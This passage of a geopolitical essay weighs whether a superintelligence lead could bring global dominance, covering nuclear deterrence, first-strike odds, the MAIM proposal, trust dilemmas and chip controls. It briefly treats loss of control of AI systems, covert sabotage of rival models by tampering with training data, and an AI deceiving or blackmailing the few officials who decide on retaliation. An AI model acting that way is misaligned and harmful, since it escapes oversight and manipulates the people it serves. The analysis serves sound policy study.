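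According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that the first country to build AGI would have to convert it into growth, political influence and military strength before gaining any supremacy. The report examines five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: faster growth and production, influence over information worldwide, new military capabilities, loss of control of the systems, and wider political effects.

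Stokes lists loss of control because a country could lose power through AGI as well as gain it. Sytsma assumes that the leading country can deploy its AI reliably everywhere. If it could not trust its systems, it would have to keep them out of power stations, banks and the army, and its economy would miss out on much of the benefit of its technological lead. A cautious follower with weaker but more reliable systems might then do better.

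China has set targets for AI adoption, so it is closer to following Ding's advice than America is. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that China also concentrates on efficient models and AI in the physical world, partly because it is short of computing power and capital. Stokes points to China's investment in robots, which some researchers think could offer another path to more general AI. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that Washington misunderstands the competition by treating the pursuit of AGI like the race for the atomic bomb.

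But China may not have enough hardware to use AI as widely as it wants. GPU cluster performance is a measure of the computing power available for training and running AI. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's total in May 2025 and China had 15%. In Sytsma's model, this would be a fivefold hardware gap. Efficient AI models need fewer chips for the same work, but American companies can use them too.

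### What a political system could change

Reinvestment, μ, looks like the parameter a government could change most directly. China already invests about 40% of its GDP, roughly twice the American share, and a one-party state can keep consumption low for years to pay for data centres. Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to spending from 0.3% of GDP, close to the recent level, to 10%, which would resemble a wartime effort.

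In his example of a stable gap, λx and λh are both −0.15, β is 0.2 and μ is 0.05. With scarce hardware and fast capital, the loop equals 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.010, and the closing forces equal 0.15 × 0.10, or 0.015, so the gaps slowly close. If B's rulers doubled μ to 0.1, the loop would rise to 0.020 and the closing forces would fall to 0.0075, and B's lead would slowly start to widen. The gap in logarithms would double about every 14 years, so a leader 1.5 times as rich as its rival would be about 2.25 times as rich 14 years later.

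Forced investment can also be wasted. If B's officials build data centres where no one needs them, as Xi worries every province will, B gets less hardware for its money, which lowers its effective μ. Democracies can also mobilise when they feel threatened. The United States devoted about 40% of its output to the Second World War at the peak. An autocracy's advantage in reinvestment is therefore greatest when voters in democracies don't yet see the competition as an emergency.

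A political system could speed up or slow down adoption, which ρ and λz describe. In a democracy, unions, professional bodies and courts can delay the use of AI, sometimes for good reasons. B can override them and set targets for how many companies use AI, but an office that installs a chatbot and ignores it counts towards the target without adding to output. A company that spends its own money has more reason to check whether the system works. Ding's explanation depends more on training than on elections, and dictatorships can train engineers.

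A state that investors distrust also pays more for capital. If the cost of capital, including depreciation, is 12% in B and 10% in A, then in the fast version of Sytsma's model A has about 30% more capital per person and is about 8% richer, other things being equal. That advantage would be useful in normal times but far too small to matter against an opponent whose technology lead doubled every year.

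Secrecy affects λx because copying helps the follower close the technology gap, so B's power to forbid exports would help it keep its lead. But the form of government has much less effect on whether AI can improve itself quickly. If self-improvement is strong, B's wasted investment and false statistics might delay its dominance without preventing it. If self-improvement is weak, the leader would need decades to pull away, which is long enough for A's better institutions to make a difference.

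## Whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence

A country whose economy had outgrown all its rivals' would still have to deal with their nuclear weapons. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have little power to make its government do anything it strongly objects to. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this comparison on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He was discussing a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and nuclear deterrence that he wrote with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official.

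North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it because some of them would probably survive an American attack. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack has a second-strike capability. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that such a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. It can therefore inflict unbearable damage on a state trying to conquer it, even if it is losing every battle and is decades behind in technology.

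The political scientist James Fearon applies this reasoning to AI in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its survival usually cares more than the one trying to overthrow it.

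North Korea is weaker evidence that nuclear weapons prevent conquest than it seems. It survived for more than fifty years after the Korean War before it tested a bomb, partly because China was its ally and its artillery could hit Seoul. But the argument for deterrence doesn't depend on North Korea. Nobody has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state, though only ten countries have built nuclear weapons.

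### Aschenbrenner's claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He argues that a state with a lead of one to three years could have as large an advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991.

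Before the ground war in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the ground war lasted 100 hours and the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided bombs, night sights and early stealth aircraft.

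He expects a lead in superintelligence to work against nuclear weapons too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If the intelligence explosion were fast, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

The Gulf War shows that better technology can help one conventional army destroy another, though the military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the new weapons did so well partly because badly trained Iraqi units prepared poor positions and posted too few guards. The war is much weaker evidence about nuclear deterrence, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Its closest equivalent to a nuclear deterrent was a force of missiles on trucks, which the coalition hunted from the air for weeks. A survey that the US Air Force commissioned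 afterwards found no indisputable proof that its aircraft had destroyed any of the launchers.

A fairer test of the comparison is whether today's American forces could have disarmed the Soviet Union of 1990. With a technological lead of more than thirty years, they could probably have destroyed most of its missiles. But the Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 long-range nuclear warheads, so if only 1% had survived, it could have retaliated with about 100.

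### How complete a first strike has to be

Before the current AI boom, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. States protect their arsenals by putting missiles in hardened silos, hiding or moving them, and having many of them. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary for the Belfer Center, Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. By 2017, more accurate missiles had raised this to about 90%.

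That is a huge change, and it happened without superintelligence. But an attacker needs to do far better than 90%. Suppose it has to destroy 200 launchers, and its chance of destroying each one doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
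| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

If each launcher carries one missile, a defence that stops nine out of ten surviving missiles has about the same effect as moving down one row.

In reality, the attacker's chances against different launchers would be linked. The attacker might find every launcher at once if it could read the enemy's communications, or miss them all because of an error in its own software. It would also struggle to know which row of the table applied. Fearon points out that a first strike depends on thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse against the real target, so he doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

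Lieber and Press think the most powerful countries can still maintain deterrence by building nuclear forces that would survive an attack, while weaker countries will struggle to do so. China has been expanding its arsenal, as their argument implies it should. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), they reported that China was on course to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and that the US Department of Defense expected it to have at least 1,500 by 2035.

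### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are probably the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, other noise drowns out the submarine's own, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. To find every submarine this way, the attacker would need sensors almost everywhere, and each submarine would have to produce a signal strong enough to separate from the background. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests using radar satellites to look for traces on the surface and underwater drones to follow what the satellites find. He thinks AI could make such projects affordable by the mid-2030s. Winter-Levy doubts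 it, because the number of drones would be enormous and most have little endurance. Some would also have to work in waters that the other side patrols. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack.

The defender can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, or keep its submarines close to home. Fearon passes on a suggestion to put them in large lakes such as Baikal and Superior.

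Submarines haven't always been safe. Lieber and Press write that during parts of the Cold War the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years. If Aschenbrenner is right that a century of progress could happen in a decade, 20 years of progress could happen in two.

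Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry missiles from one hiding place to another, look more vulnerable to AI. China and Russia rely on them. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, so better software could quickly improve its ability to find the trucks. Rivals would see no new satellites or factories to warn them of the improvement.

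The countermeasures are cheap. A country can cover stretches of road with netting, build decoy trucks or drive its launchers faster, none of which requires advanced AI. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI might help the hider more than the seeker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective.

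### Missile defence

A missile fired from Russia or China would reach the United States in about half an hour, travelling at up to 20 times the speed of sound. Defences might stop one missile, but stopping hundreds at once, mixed with decoys, is much harder. Winter-Levy cited a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

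Aschenbrenner cites Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel as an encouraging sign for missile defense. Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 drones and missiles, but more than half were slow drones. Even if defenses intercepted 99% of 1,500 nuclear warheads, 15 would get through.

The best argument that AI could change this is about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale argues that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, because so much of the price goes to engineers, lawyers and paperwork. In his example, the interceptor's price falls to $100,000 while a rival without good AI still pays $1 million for each missile.

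That example works only if the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, not ten. A tenfold cut would lower its price to $1 million, so the two sides would only break even, and decoys would then give the advantage back to the attacker.

Even a tenfold cut in costs looks difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching their rockets by 70–80%. Pimpale argues that AI would make parts cheaper too, because their prices also include a lot of office work. This may be true of some parts, but cheaper engineering will not make propellant and metal ten times cheaper.

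Cheap interceptors would still need factories, rockets and launch sites. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double in about a year just after AGI, so a seven-month lead would not produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Rivals would also see the system being built. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could bypass missile defences and reach a coastal city. Fearon adds that a desperate state might hide small bombs inside the enemy's country in advance.

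### Interference with command and control

An attacker could try to block the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. This approach requires the least construction, so a new AI system might attempt it within weeks. The attacker would need a way into the networks and an attack that works on all the important ones at once.

The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Nuclear states keep many of their most important systems off the internet and use several kinds of communication in case one fails. Pimpale thinks attackers are unlikely to hack an early-warning system outright, but that AI that finds software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could help them delay or confuse one.

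Delay would help the attacker only if it could destroy the weapons before communications came back. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens if he concludes that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure that its missiles would launch if its leaders died.

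Hackers can't properly test their software on the real networks, since the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. They would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as good as their spies' knowledge of the original. Cyberattack is probably the hardest route for outsiders to judge, because governments keep the networks and their weaknesses secret.

### Weapons nobody has thought of

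A superintelligence might also invent something that no current defence is designed to counter. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* grants that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems, and repeats a comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped Hernán Cortés, so the conquest is weaker evidence of technology's power than people often suppose.

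Fearon complains that debates about what a superintelligence could do turn into Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If a superintelligence can do anything that physics allows, somebody can always imagine a machine that beats a given defence. He suggests looking for things it could not do. It could not travel faster than light, or predict which route a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. It probably could not forecast a war whose outcome depends on millions of small events, because nobody has the information.

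Those limits still allow many new weapons, but even a brilliant design has to be turned into a weapon that works. Fearon expects delays as people argue about factories, budgets and tactics. A country with fully automated factories would have fewer such arguments, so his objection is stronger for the first years after AGI than for later ones.

In his earlier essay, pimpale suggests that the first dangerous inventions will be ones that people already expect within 20 to 50 years, because those are easier. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel without knowing how they would work. If this pattern continues, rivals might have some idea of what to prepare for. But nobody in 1914 could have learned from Wells's novel how to defend a city against atomic bombs, and an attacker would want to keep its weapon secret until using it.

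### Whether the lead would last long enough

Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on how quickly the leading state turns better AI into military power and how quickly its rivals adapt. If the leading state is faster, there may be a period when it could launch a successful first strike. Satellites, drones and interceptors take years to build and are hard to hide, so rivals would have time to adapt. But better intelligence analysis and hacking could arrive suddenly and in secret.

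A weakness of these fast methods is that the attacker would be relying on software it had barely used. Lalwani asks what a president would say if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Acting on that claim might require launching hundreds of nuclear weapons. Armed forces normally test new systems for years before trusting them with much less serious decisions.

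If the leading state is less than a year ahead, the chance that it could safely disarm another major nuclear power seems very small, perhaps one in fifty. If it were several years ahead, nobody had copied its work and its factories ran without people, the chance might be roughly one in four. Both numbers are guesses. Small nuclear powers would be in danger sooner, and so might large ones that did nothing to prepare, since most countermeasures work only if they are already in place.

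A government that adapts by spreading out its launchers, or by letting junior officers fire them, makes its weapons harder to destroy but accidents more likely. Rivals might also try to sabotage the leader's AI projects before it got that far ahead, as some writers propose.

### Dominance without conquest

Nuclear weapons protect a state from conquest much better than they protect its place in the world. Suppose country B builds superintelligence before country A, but A's nuclear deterrent still works. B can't invade A, but it could take over A's export markets, win over its allies and claim most of the resources in space. A's government would have trouble convincing anyone that it would start a nuclear war over such losses.

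IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats this kind of decline as nearly total disempowerment. Under its definition, the United States would disempower China by either removing the Communist Party or ending China's status as a great power. Deterrence defends well against the removal of the Party but poorly against the loss of great-power status.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons. B might be able to coerce nearly all of them, except those that a nuclear power was willing to fight for. B would then give orders to most governments, while a few nuclear states kept their independence. This would not be a singleton, because B couldn't prevent every threat to its supremacy, but that distinction might matter little to people in the countries B controlled.

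Fearon thinks AI would do less for conventional conquest than many people expect. Better sensors and cheap drones make crossing open ground dangerous, which should help defenders. He allows that the first country to use such weapons well might seize territory its opponent doesn't consider vital, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones.

Technology has also failed to decide many wars. The United States had far better weapons than North Vietnam and the Taliban, and lost to both. The coalition that freed Kuwait in 1991 stopped there, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. These cases show that a state can win battles without being able to rule a country, but they are less reassuring about a state with large numbers of robot soldiers and police. The United States left Vietnam and Afghanistan largely because its voters were tired of losing lives and spending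 money on the wars, and a state that occupied a country with machines might lose few of its own people.

Persuasion would let B avoid fighting. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Fearon's volume, lists manipulating a rival's political system among the abilities people have claimed for AGI. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wants. He expects propaganda to leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, as social media already has.

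But a small number of people decide whether to retaliate, so B might only need to deceive, blackmail or win over a few of them, rather than persuade a majority. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could do this reliably. B could also make honest offers. If it offered cures for cancer and cheap energy, A's citizens might vote for a government that accepted B's terms.

### How much the political system matters

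A government considering a first strike has to decide how much retaliation it could bear. Many scholars think that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters attack, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. American policy has long been based on the assumption that losing twenty cities is much worse than losing two, so the ability to destroy most of an enemy's weapons in a strike is worth having.

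Dictators might be more willing than democratic leaders to risk nuclear retaliation, as Reiter and Stam's theory of war suggests. Mao Zedong said in 1957 that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity but would destroy imperialism and leave the whole world socialist. But his nuclear policy was fairly cautious, and China kept only a small arsenal for decades. A dictator also has a lot to lose, because a nuclear strike could kill him along with his government.

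Voters do not reliably oppose using nuclear weapons. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. In that scenario, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the result is better evidence of how people value foreign lives than of how much retaliation they would accept.

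Political systems also affect how well a country can protect its weapons. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has no mobile launchers because Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on their highways. China and Russia do not need public consent to deploy them. On the other hand, Fearon thinks the biggest military benefits of AGI may go to whichever country best reorganises its arms industry, and that this depends more on the quality of its government and society than on its AI. That should favour A if its institutions are better at carrying out such a reorganisation.

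Country B's habit of hiding bad news would be especially dangerous here. If its generals believed they had a 95% chance of destroying each of A's launchers, they might tell the leadership it was 99.9%. If A had 200 launchers, the leadership would think it had about an 80% chance of destroying them all, when by the generals' real estimate about ten would survive. B would then be more likely than a better-informed government to try a first strike, and A's retaliation would make B much less likely to dominate the world afterwards.

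## What rivals could do before the lead becomes decisive

A country that expects a rival's superintelligence to make its own nuclear weapons useless has a reason to act while they still work. Premise 4, that rivals cannot stop the leader, therefore has to hold both before and after the leader builds superintelligence.

Suppose country A thinks country B's AI project has a 50% chance of giving B control of the world, which A counts as a loss of 100. Sabotage would cut that chance to 10%, reducing A's expected loss by 40. If sabotage also carries a 20% chance of a war that A counts as a loss of 100, it adds an expected loss of 20, so A has reason to go ahead. If B's success would only deprive A of some export markets, a loss of 10, sabotage would reduce A's expected loss by only 4, and A does better to leave B alone. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more decisive the advantage,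 the stronger a rival's reason to attack before the other country gains it.

The leading state could promise not to abuse its future power. In a 1995 article on the causes of war, Fearon explained why such promises often fail. Once the leading state is strong enough, nobody can make it keep them, so a rival may fight now even though both states would prefer a deal. As thezvi points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the rival would also not know what weapons it was about to face, only that waiting might be fatal.

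Governments have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Historians still argue about whether he wanted a war or only the threat of one. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to reply with. An attack by China or the United States on the other's data centres would have no close precedent.

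### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, think preventive action against AI projects could keep the peace if everyone expected it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate through AI has to assume that its rivals will disable the project before it is finished.

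Rivals would have two reasons to act before the lead became decisive. If the leading state kept control of its superintelligence, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, the AI might kill them along with everybody else.

The threatened attacks escalate in steps. The mildest is espionage against an AI company's staff and offices. The next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or bribed insiders tamper with training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than its makers expected. Open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants follow, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

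*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not their governments recognize it, and prefers it to a voluntary moratorium or an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. It dismisses a moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and because nobody has a reliable way to check compliance. It argues that satellites would easily spot a Manhattan Project, perhaps in a desert compound, and that many of the project's top researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. It also doesn't expect China to wait for the project to finish.

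To maintain the standoff, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, to build large data centres far from cities, and to promise not to fortify those centres. The promise copies the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to allow time for inspections and other checks, not to last for decades.

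### Whether the threat would work

Rivals can only sabotage a project they can see. Satellites can photograph a giant data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or designing the next generation of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on spies for that, and say that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to watch most AI companies. If *America's Superintelligence Project* is right about Chinese penetration of American labs, Beijing can already see a good deal. But that report calls for much tighter security, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that laboratories protect their models from terrorists. Measures that keep out terrorists would also hinder the foreign spies on whom MAIM depends, unless governments replaced those spies with inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report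 only whether it is breaking the rules, which would protect its other secrets.

For sabotage to work, the project also has to be easy to damage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars. They seem right about missiles, but hacking mostly causes delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, their example of covert sabotage, wrecked perhaps a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. A laboratory with backup copies of its model might recover faster. The leader's AI would also be the best tool available for finding flaws in the leader's defences, so hacking might get harder just as the project became dangerous.

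It is unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI moves towards superintelligence gradually, and every step also makes a better commercial product. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to separate destabilising projects from ordinary services, and they treat AI that improves itself with little human involvement as the main danger. But AI systems already do part of the research that goes into their successors, so a rival would have to decide how much of this to tolerate. It could set the limit so low that it attacked companies that were only improving their chatbots, or so high that it acted too late.

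Even with a clear threshold for acting, A could respond too late. Suppose its spies need two months to notice that B has crossed the threshold, its leaders need one month to decide what to do, and its hackers need two months to get in. A can then act after five months, which is soon enough if B takes six months from the threshold to superintelligence, but too late if B takes only three.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that AGI's first-mover advantage is so large that states would race instead of deterring each other, with each side launching an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from launching first. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that leaders might run terrible risks to win. They contrast a possible double-digit percentage risk of losing control with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million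 chance of igniting the atmosphere. But they argue that racing would fail because rivals would disable the project before it finished. Which view is right depends on whether rivals could detect and sabotage a project faster than its developer could complete the final stage, which nobody yet knows.

Finally, rivals have to believe the threat to attack their data centres. They might doubt it, because a state that lost its data centres would still have all its nuclear weapons, and its public would be furious. But Ukrainian drones destroyed several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025 without provoking a nuclear reply, so a limited attack on a nuclear power's most valuable equipment doesn't always lead to catastrophe. Covert attacks carry less risk, and the unpredictability of training helps to hide them, but they can't deter a government that mistakes them for ordinary engineering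 problems.

If a state were openly within a year of a decisive advantage, there is perhaps a 90% chance that its rivals would try to sabotage it by hacking, and perhaps a 10% chance that they would fire missiles at its data centres. Both figures are guesses. Hacking would probably slow the leader down, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to do much more than that, and its name overstates how assured the malfunction would be.

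### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use only the racers' own assumptions to argue against the West racing and hoping to survive its rivals' sabotage.

Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, they say, only if it improved military power in a sudden leap and undermined nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states would keep up with their own projects, or see the result coming and intervene. The case for racing also assumes that governments are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence could do.

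A rival that fits this description would treat an American project as a threat to its existence, and might prefer a limited attack to permanent helplessness. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very advanced AI, in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Good security would not solve the problem, because if China couldn't keep pace by stealing the research, it would have more reason to use force.

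They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but they argue that China would then not be racing, so the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, which is hard with so many chips, power lines and researchers to hide. China might also think it had a good chance of winning, but that requires a race so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

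The first of these ways to avoid war applies more widely than Katzke and Futerman allow. China could build superintelligence because it wants faster growth, without believing that the first owner could rule the world. American leaders would then have a reason to race, and China would have little reason to attack. The third also looks fairly close to the present situation, since a country seven months behind may still hope to catch up. Katzke and Futerman show that racing could lead to war, but the United States chose not to attack China's nuclear programme, which suggests that states often put up with threats that, in theory, they should attack.

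A decisive lead would create dangers besides war. The sudden leap in capability that would make superintelligence decisive would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it, making loss of control more likely. A system that could overpower foreign armies would also give whoever ran it similar power at home.

### Trust dilemmas and prisoner's dilemmas

People often say that a race is inevitable because it is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each player would rather hold back, provided that the other does too. The first table uses their numbers, with A's score before B's. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the player who holds back and the 0 to the one who races, which contradicts their text, so those scores are swapped here.)

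| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second changes a single number, the score for racing alone.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the trust dilemma, A holds back if it is confident enough that B will. If p is the probability that B holds back and w is the score for racing alone, A should hold back when

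10p > wp + (1 − p), or p > 1 / (11 − w)

When w is 2, A needs to be only 11% sure that B will cooperate, which is why Katzke and Futerman say that checks on a treaty could be far from perfect. The threshold rises to 50% when w is 9 and 67% when w is 9.5, and once w reaches 10, no amount of trust is enough.

So the hopeful conclusion depends heavily on how much a government values winning alone. A government that only wants to survive has little to gain from building superintelligence when no rival is trying to, because doing so would add risks of war and loss of control to a situation that was already safe. A government that wants supremacy might score winning alone at 12. Katzke and Futerman assume the first kind of government, but real governments usually want some of both.

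MAIM could help by lowering w, the payoff from racing alone. Suppose winning alone is worth 12, but sabotage by a rival would leave the racer with 1. If sabotage succeeds more than about 18% of the time, racing alone is worth less on average than the 10 from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. MAIM and a treaty therefore fit together better than their proponents suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues call treaties toothless unless they are backed by force, while Katzke and Futerman think fear of war might be all the enforcement a treaty needs.

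Each side would still need some way to tell whether the other was racing. Katzke and Futerman cite research on arms control which finds that inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating without learning military secrets. Treaties tend to work when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and isn't built into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects would meet both conditions and could be checked with satellites, whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring built into chips. That seems too optimistic, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell AI to the public and use much the same chips and methods for their products as for their most ambitious research.

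### Denying chips

Rivals can also slow a project by refusing to sell it what it needs. The United States does this to China, even though the United States is ahead. In November 2026 the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes a new American rule against a common workaround, in which Chinese firms use American chips in data centres outside China. The rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States.

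*If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is near, and otherwise cost American companies the world's largest chip market. It adds that AI progress has levelled off, but Epoch AI's index has risen steadily. The first argument is better, but it overlooks the reason for acting early. In RAND's simulations, denial worked best before the gap had grown large, and by the time everyone agrees that superintelligence is near, the leader may have all the chips it needs.

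Suppose the leading state doubles its stock of chips every year. After six months of a total embargo, it would still have about 71% of the chips it would otherwise have had. If it could reach superintelligence within those six months by improving its software, the embargo would probably not stop it.

China can retaliate by restricting exports of minerals, one of the few things it could withhold if the United States pulled far ahead. When Washington extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, Beijing responded with sweeping controls on rare earth exports, and both sides later shelved their measures. China had also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026.

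### The countries in the middle

Several smaller countries could disrupt a leader's chip supply more than China could. The Dutch company ASML makes chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them. Japan supplies many of the materials. None of these countries is likely to build superintelligence first, but the United States needs all of them to stay ahead.

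They could therefore ask for something in return, such as access to the best American AI on the same terms as American companies. They could back this request by threatening to sell to China, though Japan and South Korea would find that hard to do because they rely on American troops for protection. Their bargaining power also shrinks as the leader learns to make the equipment itself, so they would have to bargain early.

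A supplier might ask the leading state to build a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries. The supplier would then have to check much more than how the state trained that one system, because the state could retrain it later or build another without the restriction.

So far the United States has been quicker than its suppliers to organise. In November 2026 it signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The signatories promise to cooperate against theft and smuggling. They include two Gulf monarchies but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, so neither democracy nor importance as a supplier fully explains the membership.

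### Whether states would resist a dictatorship harder

The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in the 1980s that states form alliances against threats, not simply against whoever is strongest. The early Cold War fits his theory. Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States against the Soviet Union, even though the United States was stronger and far richer. Since 1991 no large coalition has formed against the United States, despite its enormous power.

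Other powers may have been less inclined to unite against the United States because it is a democracy. An open government lets foreigners see what it is planning and lobby against it, and allies have some influence through shared institutions. But the United States is also an ocean away from most other powers. Jack Levy and William Thompson found that, over five centuries, European states tended to unite against the strongest land power but not against the strongest sea power. The Soviet Union, unlike the United States, could have sent its army to Paris by land. There are too few historical cases to separate the effect of democracy from that of geography.

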